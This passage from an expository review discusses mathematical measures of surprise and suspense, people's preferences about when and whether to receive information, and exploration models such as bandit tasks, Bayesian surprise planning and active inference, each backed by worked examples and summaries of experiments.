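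This distance differs most from the KL divergence when a near-certainty proves wrong. If a team with a 50% chance of winning loses, the belief that it will win falls by 0.5. If the team had a 99% chance, the belief falls by 0.99, about twice as much, but the posterior-weighted KL divergence is 6.6 bits instead of 1. An upset can therefore make up a much larger share of total surprise in bits than under Ely and colleagues' measure.

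The table compares three ways a match between two equal teams could go when the spectator gets news only at half-time and at the end. Surprise and suspense are calculated from one team's chance of winning, and each figure is the expected total for the whole match.

| Favourite's chance at half-time | Surprise | Suspense | KL surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (nothing learned yet) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
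| 75% | 0.625 | 0.683 | 1 |
| 85% | 0.605 | 0.707 | 1 |

A match gives the most surprise when the half-time favourite has a 75% chance of winning, and the most suspense when the favourite has an 85% chance, because the two halves are then equally suspenseful. Ely and colleagues prove that the most suspenseful plan always divides suspense equally between periods. Under this plan, uncertainty falls steadily, and reversals become rarer but larger. A sport could achieve this by awarding the win to the last team to score and shrinking the goal as the match goes on.

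The best plan for surprise is less steady. With three periods, one team should become a 75% favourite in the first. In the second, it should either win outright or fall back to 50%, with equal probability. The last period should settle any match still open. Half of all matches end early with a total surprise of 0.5, while the others reach 1. If an organiser cut the less surprising half, spectators would expect every favourite to be pulled back and the comeback would surprise nobody, just as readers come to expect a final twist from a novelist who always adds one.

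In Ely and colleagues' model, the order in which American states hold their primaries has no effect on expected suspense or surprise if it does not affect who wins each state. The most exciting length for a series is best-of-five when the better team wins 70% of games, but best-of-23 when it wins 60%. The model also implies that spoilers are the worst way to reveal a plot, because they reveal it all at once. However, Nicholas Christenfeld and Jonathan Leavitt reported in 2011 that readers prefer spoilers. Ely and colleagues doubt this result because readers preferred spoilers only when the experimenters announced them, so they may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

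### Why total belief change cannot explain timing

The last column of the table is the same in every row. By the chain rule, the expected KL surprises of successive periods add up to the entropy that they remove:

Σ E[KL(pₜ‖pₜ₋₁)] = H(p₀) − E[H(p_T)]

When the result is known, the last term is zero and the total is the entropy of the prior. For two evenly matched teams, the total is 1 bit, whether the news comes in the first minute, in the last minute or gradually. The squared change in belief has the same property, which Ely and colleagues call a "budget of variance". Frankel and Kamenica show that every measure of the value of news in some decision has this property.

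A person who enjoyed each bit equally would therefore not care when it arrived. In Bennett and colleagues' experiment, such a person would pay nothing to learn the result early, because the lottery result provides the same bit for free at the end of the trial. A simple taste for belief change can explain why people want to know something they would otherwise never learn, but not why they want to know it sooner.

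One way to repair the account is to value each period at the square root of its expected information gain. A match that delivers its one bit of information at the end is then worth 1. If the half-time score creates an 89% favourite, each half brings about 0.5 bits and the match is worth 1.41. Ely and colleagues allow for this version of suspense, with entropy in place of variance. The half-time favourite that maximises it is slightly stronger than the one that maximises their own measure.

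Applying a nonlinear scale to realised surprise has less predictable effects. When each surprise is squared, the match with the 89% favourite still scores higher, by 1.39 to 1, even though squaring might seem to favour a single large surprise. This is because the favourite loses 11% of the time, and that upset brings 3.2 bits, or more than 10 when squared. A nonlinear scale can explain a preference for gradual news but not for early news, because neither version distinguishes a single announcement today from the same announcement next week.

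Discounting can explain that, because it makes a bit worth less the later it arrives. A penalty for remaining uncertainty has the same effect. If the penalty each second is proportional to the remaining entropy, learning 1 bit nine seconds early avoids nine seconds of the penalty on that bit. With such a penalty, disliking uncertainty predicts the same choices as liking belief change and wanting it sooner. The success of the penalty model in Bennett and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show which of these motives people have.

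### Suspense in a card game

Ely and colleagues had no direct evidence that people feel suspense as they define it. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019) tested this in *The critical moment is coming* with 263 people and a game based on blackjack, in which the player's total had to stay below a limit. In each turn, the player saw two cards and rated suspense from 1 to 5 before a spinning wheel chose one of the cards with equal probability.

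Two groups of players saw the same cards under different rules. One group lost if their total reached the limit at any time. For the other group, only the final total counted, and negative cards could bring a high total back down, so the same pair of cards could be decisive for one group and harmless for the other. The differences between the groups' ratings correlated at 0.80 with the differences that Ely and colleagues' measure predicts, so the players were not reacting only to the cards.

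Li and colleagues then compared seven explanations of the ratings. The middle column shows how much better each explanation fit the average ratings than random responding did, measured in log-likelihood.

| What suspense depends on | Improvement | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Expected absolute change in belief | 10.06 | 131 |
| Expected squared change in belief | 8.70 | 7 |
| Expected fall in entropy | 8.62 | 14 |
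| Chance of losing | 8.36 | 6 |
| Current uncertainty | 7.47 | 52 |
| Closeness of the total to the limit | 6.65 | 40 |
| Expected KL divergence | 5.97 | 13 |

Li and colleagues took this as a sign that variance may not be the most natural measure of suspense. But when the two possible next beliefs are equally likely and the current belief is halfway between them, the expected absolute change in belief equals the standard deviation, which is the measure in Ely and colleagues' main version. The result therefore supports Ely and colleagues more than it seems to.

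The poor result for KL divergence is also doubtful. Under the same condition, the expected KL divergence from the current belief equals the expected fall in entropy, so the two should have fitted equally well. The calculation may have started from the belief before the two cards appeared, or taken the divergence in the other direction. Either way, the table is weak evidence against Bayesian surprise.

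More than a third of the players fit a measure other than expected belief change, such as plain uncertainty or closeness to the limit. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2021), a longer paper on the game, found that most simple rules of this kind cannot track the rise and fall of suspense across a wide range of games, and confirmed that expected belief change can.

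Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, tested whether people seek out suspense, which ratings of suspense do not show. They estimated each team's chance of winning, minute by minute, in 2.8 million matches of the video game League of Legends, and looked at whether players started another match within an hour. Players were more likely to continue after suspenseful matches, especially if they had lost, but less likely after surprising ones.

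Studies of spectators have found different effects of surprise. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study of 80 tennis matches in which surprise raised viewing two to five times as much as suspense did, and a study of 540 football matches in which suspense mattered much more. In *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, Simonov, Ursu and Zheng studied when viewers joined and left broadcasts of a video game, and found that suspense had a positive effect but surprise had little. Suspense attracts viewers more consistently, perhaps because they can see a suspenseful moment coming and tune in, whereas a surprise is over before they can do so.

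### Good news and bad news

None of the measures discussed so far depends on whether the news is good or bad. Learning the outcome gives 1 bit of information whether there was a 50% chance of a prize or a 50% chance of a fine. *Curiosity or savouring?* (van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people are equally curious about both.

Participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, where each colour stood for a sum of money. The computer drew one marble, and the participant won or lost the sum for its colour. In three experiments, 100 people rated their curiosity about the result, knowing that they had a 50% chance of seeing it regardless of their rating. In a fourth, 34 people could see the result only by waiting another three to six seconds, and they chose to wait in 45% of trials.

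Curiosity rose with uncertainty by about the same amount for gains and losses, and it was higher for gains overall. Van Lieshout and colleagues therefore conclude that wanting to know and wanting good news are separate motives. The effect of uncertainty fits George Loewenstein's information gap theory, in which people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge. A simple preference for belief change could explain why participants waited, because those who did not wait never saw the result.

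However, the experiments' measure of uncertainty depended on the sums as well as the odds. A vase with ten marbles of each colour has an entropy of 1 bit whether the colours are worth 10 and 20 cents or 10 and 90. The experiments therefore support a link between wanting information and uncertainty in general, but not entropy in particular. They also tested only mild bad news, since the losses were no more than 90 euro cents.

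People combine the two motives in different proportions. In one test, 257 people were going to receive the sum of two random prizes and could find out one of them in advance. To reduce uncertainty about the total, they should have asked about the prize with the wider range, whatever its average. About one in six followed the range alone, but roughly half favored both a wider range and a higher average. When the prizes were replaced with losses, people tended to ask about the smaller one.

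One explanation is savouring: a person who knows that a treat is coming can enjoy the wait, so good news is better early. But early bad news spoils the wait. With an even chance of a prize, early news benefits people on average only if a certain prize is more than twice as pleasant to look forward to as the even chance. Kreps and Porteus needed the same kind of curve as this one, which relates pleasure to probability.

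Zhu and colleagues propose that people instead seek anticipated prediction errors. Before choosing, a person imagines getting the news and how much better or worse than expected it would be. The good and bad surprises would cancel out on average, but people imagine the good ones more readily. To test this, they asked people to choose between learning at once which of two pictures they would see in 20 seconds and not being told in advance. They analysed the choices of 69 participants.

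| Possible pictures | Chose to find out |
|---|---|
| Erotic or neutral | 72% |
| Erotic or gruesome | 60% |
| Neutral or gruesome | 43% |

The news carries 1 bit of information in every row, so a model with a fixed reward for information predicts the same choices throughout. The prediction-error model fitted much better than this model, but its advantage over a model with separate rewards for good, neutral and bad news was far smaller.

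The equations also make a sharper prediction that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. In log odds, the preference in the middle row should be twice the sum of the preferences in the other two rows. That would be 78%, well above the observed 60%, although an average over such different people is only a rough test.

Animals may not want information for its own sake either. A signal that regularly comes before food can become attractive in itself, while a signal for no food has little effect. An animal would then choose the informative option only for the good signal. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons fit this account because they do not seek signals that announce only bad outcomes. Rats choose the informative option even without a distinct signal for a good outcome, which suggests that they value the information itself. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information, and the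 researchers who tested them argue that ordinary conditioning, which is widespread among animals, may therefore not be enough to produce the preference.

### Paying not to know

People sometimes avoid information. Van Lieshout and colleagues cite evidence that people pay to remain ignorant of bad news and often prefer not to learn the results of a medical test. Investors' reluctance to look at bad news is called the ostrich effect.

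Liking or disliking Bayesian surprise cannot by itself explain why someone avoids bad news but not good news. The measure is never negative, so a person who enjoys surprise would have no reason to avoid any news. A person who dislikes it would have a reason to avoid bad news, but also good news. The explanation must therefore depend partly on what the news is about.

Gul and colleagues found the same problem in a setting without frightening news. They asked 125 students to pick one of three boxes and decide how to open them. In one version, one box held $10, and in another, two boxes each held $10. Students could have their own box opened first, which showed them immediately whether they had won, or have the other two opened first, a minute apart.

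When one of the three boxes contains a prize, opening another box before one's own either rules out a win or raises the chance of winning from a third to a half. Most students preferred to open another box first. When two boxes contain prizes, opening another box first either guarantees a win or lowers the chance from two thirds to a half, and students were more inclined to open their own box immediately.

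The two versions differ only in that winning and losing are exchanged. In both, the total information is 0.918 bits, and the gradual method gives an average of 0.252 bits with the first box and 0.667 with the second. Bayesian surprise therefore predicts the same preference in both versions, even with a nonlinear scale or discounting. So do Ely and colleagues' measures and the Kreps-Porteus model.

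Gul and colleagues suggest that people put special weight on the best and worst moments of an experience. With one prize, the gradual method adds a high point for some losers, who reach a 50% chance of winning when they would otherwise never have been above 33%. With two prizes, it adds a low point for some winners, who fall to 50% when they would otherwise never have been below 67%. The same reasoning may apply to a pregnant woman who chooses an invasive but conclusive test over a screening test that could leave her worrying for weeks.

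### Choosing to be hard to predict

A taste for surprise can also affect which risks people take. In *Randomization, Surprise, and Adversarial Forecasters*, Corrao, Fudenberg and colleagues (2026) describe someone who cares about the outcome and also enjoys it being hard to forecast. They imagine an opponent who knows the odds and makes the best possible forecast. The person's total utility is the expected value of the outcome plus the opponent's expected error.

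In their example, a fan values a win at 1 and a loss at −1. If the team wins with probability p, the best forecast of the result is its average, 2p − 1. With the squared error as the measure of surprise and γ as the strength of the fan's taste for it, the total is

V(p) = 2p − 1 + 4γp(1 − p)

A fan with γ = 1 would most like the team to have a 75% chance of winning, which gives a total of 1.25, compared with 1 for a certain win. A fan with γ of 0.5 or less would prefer a certain win.

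The choice of error matters here. If the opponent states a probability and the error is minus its logarithm, the fan's surprise at the result is Shannon surprise. It is also Bayesian surprise, because the result removes all uncertainty. The expected error is then entropy, which falls so steeply near certainty that a fan who values surprise at all would want some risk of losing. At γ = 0.5, with entropy in nats, the ideal chance of a win is 98% instead of 100%. Corrao and colleagues' formal conditions exclude this case because the logarithmic error has no upper limit.

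The model also applies to timing. People who put more weight on suspense at the final result prefer to delay the news, while those who put more weight on earlier suspense prefer to hear it early. Some people whose weights fall in between prefer to learn part of it in advance. These weights serve the same purpose as discounting in the timing argument, but they can favour late news as well as early news.

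The model's most unusual prediction is that a person who enjoys surprise may deliberately make mistakes even when useful information is free. Studying a problem before choosing improves the choice, but it also makes the payoff easier to predict. I. J. Good's theorem does not apply to such a person, because it assumes that only the outcome matters. Accuracy could also rise and then fall as the stakes grow, because people learn little when little is at stake and value the surprise more when a lot is at stake. Nerves could also make people less accurate at high stakes, so a test would need to show that the people who make these mistakes are the ones who choose unpredictable outcomes elsewhere.

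## Exploration in sequences of choices

Trying a new restaurant may mean a worse meal tonight but better meals for years afterwards. In a sequence of choices, information that comes too late for the present choice can still improve later ones. Researchers use the term exploration for choosing an option to gain such information, and exploitation for choosing whatever already looks best.

The diner has to choose before tasting anything, so the choice cannot depend on how much the meal will change their beliefs. It can depend on how much they expect to learn. A simple rule gives each option a score:

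score = expected reward + w × expected information gain

The weight w is how much reward the chooser would give up for one nat of information. The exploration bonuses described earlier serve a similar purpose in machine learning, although VIME calculates its bonus from belief changes that have already happened.

### Two plays on two machines

Suppose a gambler has two plays left and can use either of two slot machines, a setup psychologists call a two-armed bandit. The gambler knows from long experience that the old machine pays 1 on exactly 60% of plays. The new machine could have any payout rate, so the gambler starts with a flat prior, Beta(1,1). The table uses a weight of 1.

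| Option | Expected reward | Expected gain, in nats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| New machine, first play | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| New machine, after a win | 0.667 | 0.137 | 0.803 |
| New machine, after a loss | 0.333 | 0.137 | 0.470 |

The gambler tries the new machine first, stays with it after a win and returns to the old one after a loss. After the first play, the expected information from another play of the new machine falls from 0.193 nats to 0.137. With a weight below 0.52, the gambler would never try the new machine.

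With this exploration, the gambler can expect to win 1.13 over two plays, compared with 1.20 from using the old machine twice. Someone who wants only money can avoid this mistake by working out in advance what they would do after each result. With three plays left, the best plan that begins with the new machine is still expected to win slightly less than staying with the old one (1.78 against 1.80), but with four it is expected to win more (2.43 against 2.40). The planner therefore explores when there are enough plays left to use what they learn, even without any reward for information.

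*Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that "exploration" and "exploitation" are only an observer's labels for the actions of planners that take account of how their own beliefs may change. Such planning soon becomes too slow, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Using a weighted information term instead takes less computation, but the term doesn't depend on how many choices remain. With a weight of 1, the gambler would try the new machine even on the last play, when the information is useless.

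### Planning for information

A learner might also have no reward to pursue and simply want to learn as much as possible. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out the best plan for such a learner. Realised Bayesian surprises do not add up, as in the earlier example of tails followed by heads, so it is not obvious that the learner can treat each one as a reward and maximise the total. The table gives the surprise, in nats, from two plays on the new machine, first added up play by play and then calculated from the first belief to the last.

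| Results | Probability | Sum of the two surprises | Start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 2/3 | 0.265 | 0.432 |
| One win, one loss | 1/3 | 0.458 | 0.125 |
| Average | | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The two methods rank the results in opposite orders, so a learner rewarded for each surprise would get more reward from conflicting evidence than from evidence that settles the question. Sun and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a thousand observations of an outcome that has three possible values, where the sum of the surprises never falls but the distance from the prior goes up and down.

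The averages agree because of the chain rule described in the section on neural coding, so a planner can safely add up gains that are still in the future. Sun and colleagues use this to define the value of an action a when there are τ steps left:

value(a, τ) = expected gain from a + E[value of the best next action, τ − 1]

The average E is over the possible results of a, and the beliefs on the right are those the learner would hold after each result. The learner's past gain is the same for every plan, so maximising expected future gain also maximises expected total gain.

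The exact calculation takes too long for all but short plans. With two actions and two possible results, looking ten steps ahead means checking about a million sequences. Sun and colleagues propose a shortcut in which the learner plans as if its beliefs would not change, takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. They proved that the error in the values is at most proportional to 1/c², where c measures the evidence about the least-tried action, including the prior's contribution. The gains shrink only as 1/c, so the error also becomes small relative to the gains, provided that the learner can get from any state to any other.

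They tested the shortcut in a simulated world of 60 states. Two clusters of five states, where moves have random results, lie at either end of a corridor of 50 states where every move has a certain result. Nearly everything worth learning is in the clusters. The test compared four learners over 4,000 steps:

- One chose at random and had trouble getting through the corridor.
- One used realised surprise as its reward, much as Storck and colleagues' program had done in 1995. It never left the first cluster, because corridor moves stopped being surprising after a few tries.
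- One always took the action with the highest immediate expected gain. It did travel between the clusters, but learned more slowly than the planner.
- The planner used the shortcut and learned the most, especially early on.

The third learner goes wrong because it ignores where an action leads. It learns almost nothing from a step into the corridor, but it may learn a lot at the far end. Even a learner that plans ahead can miss this gain if it discounts the future too steeply. With a discount of 10% per step, a gain 50 steps away counts for half a percent of its value, compared with 61% at a discount of 1%. Sun and colleagues show only one typical run, so the experiment illustrates the argument but does not measure how large the advantage usually is.

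### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed active inference, a theory of perception and action. *Active inference and learning* states its premise as "everything minimises variational free energy", the quantity introduced earlier as an upper limit on Shannon surprise. According to Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, an observer can do this by changing its beliefs to fit what it senses, or by acting on the world so that what it senses fits its beliefs. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or turn it on.

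For future actions the observations are missing, so the theory uses an average called the expected free energy. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, write it as

G(a) = −E[log P(o|C)] − E[KL(posterior‖prior)]

and give actions with a low G a higher chance of being chosen. Here o is the outcome, and C stands for the agent's preferences, which the theory expresses as probabilities. An outcome the agent wants counts as one it expects. The first term is therefore the average Shannon surprise of the outcome, judged by what the agent would like to happen. The second is the expected information gain with a minus sign, so the agent favours actions that it expects to change its beliefs.

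A theory can consistently tell agents to seek Bayesian surprise now and avoid Shannon surprise later, because large changes of belief make later results less surprising. On the new slot machine, the gambler's Shannon surprise at the next result averages 0.693 nats. If the gambler knew the payout rate, it would average 0.5 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the expected information gain from the first play. Avoiding surprise would not lead the agent to hide in a dark room, where everything is predictable, because a room without food is very surprising to an agent that expects to eat.

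Konaka and Honda (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, object that the theory assumes an equal and constant weighting of reward and information. The formula does add the two terms one to one, since both are in nats. But nothing in it determines how many nats a prize is worth. Gijsen and colleagues set this with a parameter λ, which makes a win e^(2λ) times as probable as a loss under the agent's preferences. The slot machine scores then become

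−G = 2λ × probability of a win + expected information gain + a constant

This is the weighted rule with w = 1/(2λ). An agent tries the new machine first if its λ is below 0.97, but not if it is higher. The equal weighting is therefore less restrictive than it looks, but only because the theory does not specify the real trade-off, which must be assumed or fitted to data.

A fixed, positive λ still cannot describe someone whose curiosity changes from one moment to the next, or someone who avoids information. Konaka and Honda's own model allows both by letting the weight vary over time and become negative. When they applied it to a rat choosing between two options, the weight was negative, meaning the rat preferred the option it already knew more about. The weight rose when the rat could expect to learn more. However, a habit of repeating the last choice would look much the same, and their choice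 rule has no separate term for habit.

A related prediction is that people like to keep their options open. Suppose an agent minimises KL(predicted‖preferred) to make the outcomes it predicts match those it prefers. This divergence equals −E[log preferred] minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so the agent favours outcomes that are spread out as well as good. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reported in 2015 that this kind of surprise minimisation explained people's choices between two options better than utility maximisation did. People also favoured spread-out outcomes in a control task without explicit payoffs.

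That result does not show that people seek information, because someone who already knows the odds learns nothing from spread-out outcomes. The second term of G is then zero, and Gijsen and colleagues' version of the theory predicts no preference for spread-out outcomes.

### Choosing to see the result

In most bandit experiments, people see the result of whatever they choose, so they end up knowing most about the options that pay best. This makes it hard to tell whether they chose an option for its reward or for its information. Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues (2021), in *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit*, separated these two motives by hiding some of the results.

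On each of 160 trials, 24 adults chose between a square and a triangle. The good shape won a point 85% of the time and lost one otherwise, while the bad shape had the opposite odds. The shapes swapped roles every 17 to 23 trials without warning. One shape appeared on each side of the screen, and participants saw the result only if they chose the shape on a particular side. They knew in advance which side that was. Both shapes were equally informative, since learning about one also meant learning about the other.

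Participants chose the good shape 87% of the time when it was on the side that showed results, but 66% of the time when it was on the other side. They therefore gave up points to see results. The difference shrank slightly over the trials after each swap, as participants became surer which shape was good.

Horvath and colleagues compared five models of these choices. One chose at random, and one repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss. The others kept track of the probability that each shape was good and used it to maximise expected reward, expected Bayesian surprise, or a mixture:

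score = λ × expected reward + (1 − λ) × expected Bayesian surprise

Here λ is a mixing weight, unlike the λ in active inference. The mixture fitted best for 18 of the 24 participants. In simulations with the participants' fitted settings, it chose the good shape 85% and 66% of the time in the two situations, close to the participants' actual rates.

The average λ was 0.27. Expected reward ranges from −0.7 to 0.7 in this task, while expected surprise never exceeds 0.23 nats, so this λ does not mean that information mattered almost three times as much as points. A participant with the average λ would choose the side that shows results even if the shape there had only a one in three chance of being the good one.

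This is good evidence that people take expected information into account, but it does not show that they value it for its own sake. Seeing a result helps with the next choice, so someone planning ahead to win points would also give up some points to see it. Horvath and colleagues' mixture looks only one step ahead, and they did not test a model that plans the best sequence of choices. Until such a model is tested, the information term could simply reflect planning. They also describe their study as exploratory because of its modest sample.

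### The two-step task

Gijsen and colleagues looked for the same influence in four existing datasets. In the two-step task, a participant first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other option's second stage 30% of the time. The participant then chooses between two further options. Their chances of being rewarded drift slowly, so people have a reason to recheck options they have neglected.

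The table compares active inference with the standard model of the task, which learns the value of each option from rewards and has no information term. The last two columns give the estimated share of participants whom active inference described better, using two common ways of penalising complex models.

| Data | People | First penalty (AIC) | Second penalty (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
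| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Electric shocks, two conditions | 36 | 41% and 50% | 65% and 66% |

Active inference clearly did better only in the two smallest datasets. Participants in those experiments had received especially thorough explanations of the task. Some reported visiting one of the second stages several times and then aiming for the other, which looks like exploration.

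Even there, the information term may not explain the better fit. The two models also learn differently, since active inference holds a whole distribution over each payoff rate and the standard model holds a single estimate. To score the first choice, active inference adds up the scores of both options at the next stage, while the part of the standard model that plans ahead counts only the better one. In the Magic Carpet and Spaceship data, the advantage of active inference correlated strongly with how much participants used their knowledge of the task's structure (0.71 and 0.63), but only weakly to moderately with how much weight they gave information.

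About half of all participants had a λ low enough for information to affect their choices. Simulations of these people still switched between second stages much less than the real participants did. In most of the data sets, people who cared mainly about reward won slightly more than these participants, by as much as 12% in Magic Carpet. Gijsen and colleagues point out that participants have little influence over their winnings in this task, so exploring has little chance of increasing them.

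Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, reported clearer support for active inference. Over 120 trials, 25 people chose between two paths to collect apples. The safe path always gave six apples, and the risky path gave an average of 9.6 or 2.4, depending on a context that changed at random. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context, and they usually did. Active inference fitted their choices better than two basic reinforcement learning models.

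People who cared only about apples would also have paid the ranger, once they knew what the paths yielded. Without the information, either path gives six apples on average. With it, they can take the risky path only in the good context, which raises the average to 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying. The frequent questions are therefore not evidence that people valued information beyond its use. The study's active inference model also had separate adjustable weights for reward and each of two kinds of uncertainty, so its success does not support the equal weighting that Konaka and Honda criticised. Brain recordings linked expected free energy to activity near the front of the brain.

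### Novelty and random rooms

People may be drawn to unfamiliar options simply because they like novelty, as well as for the information they could gain. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, studied a task in which people had to make many choices before reaching a reward and the environment sometimes changed abruptly. Novelty guided people's exploration until they first found the reward. Surprise sped up their learning about how the environment worked and which actions were worth repeating. Although people learned how the environment worked, they mostly chose actions that had been rewarded before.

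This division of roles fits the theories of change detection discussed earlier, where surprise determines how quickly an observer should discard old beliefs. Surprise plays the same role in Gijsen and colleagues' learning model, where a large Shannon surprise makes older evidence fade faster. In both cases, surprise affects choices through what people learn from a result, whereas expected information gain affects choices before there is any result.

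*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested novelty against information gain more directly, using a version of the noisy TV problem. Participants searched for a goal in a network of 58 pictures, choosing among three actions at each one. Fifty of the pictures formed a random region, where two of the actions led to another of the fifty by chance and the third always led back out. A learner seeking information should eventually lose interest in this region, while one seeking novelty or Shannon surprise should keep returning.

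Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers arranged the network so that each person would in practice find only one. Of the 57 people in the analysis, those who had found the 2-franc goal spent the most time searching afterwards. Their searches were no shorter in the fifth round than in the second, and they kept going into the random region. Getting lost does not explain this, because at least three quarters of all participants got each link on the route to the goal right when asked to draw the network at the end. Simulated novelty-seeking learners behaved in much the same way, but the researchers had fitted them to these data and present the match as a check rather than a prediction.

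These results count against the idea that people explore as ideal seekers of information, but they are weaker evidence against information gain in general. As with television snow, a learner who treats each of the fifty pictures separately, or who forgets earlier visits, could keep learning from the random region for a long time. People who had found only 2 francs also had a good reason to keep looking, since better goals existed. Those who had found the 4-franc goal are a cleaner test because they had nothing more to win. They explored the random region much less, but some still spent appreciable time there.

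### Anticipating surprise about outcomes

"Anticipated surprise" can also be defined without reference to learning. Chan and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A multi-stage anticipated surprise model with dynamic expectation for economic decision-making*, define surprise as the difference between what a person gets and the average they expected. In their model, people imagine these differences before choosing and pick the option with the best total. Large differences count disproportionately more, and disappointments count more than pleasant surprises of the same size.

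Suppose a person can choose $5 for certain, a 50% chance of $10, or a 1% chance of $500, each worth $5 on average. In one illustration, Chan and Toyoizumi raise the size of a difference to the power of 1.5 and multiply disappointments by 2.5.

| Option | Anticipated surprise | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 50% chance of $10 | −8.4 | 1 |
| 1% chance of $500 | 82 | 0.08 |

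The person prefers the lottery ticket to the certain $5, and the certain $5 to the even gamble, a common pattern in experiments. Someone who wanted the most information about the outcome would rank the even gamble first and the certain $5 last. The two measures give different rankings because anticipated surprise depends on the amount of money at stake and whether the news is good, while information gain depends only on the probabilities.

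When news arrives in stages, the model compares the expected winnings at each stage with those at the previous stage and adds up the results. Suppose the person with the even gamble will first hear that their chance of $10 has become either 75% or 25%. The total falls from −8.4 to −9.0, so the prospect of interim news makes the gamble less attractive, although the total expected information gain is still 1 bit. Chan and Toyoizumi use such effects to explain how people play blackjack, where players learn more about their prospects after they can no longer change their decision. The model applies to gambles with known odds and similar average payoffs, so it does not explain why someone would try an unfamiliar slot machine to find out how often it pays.
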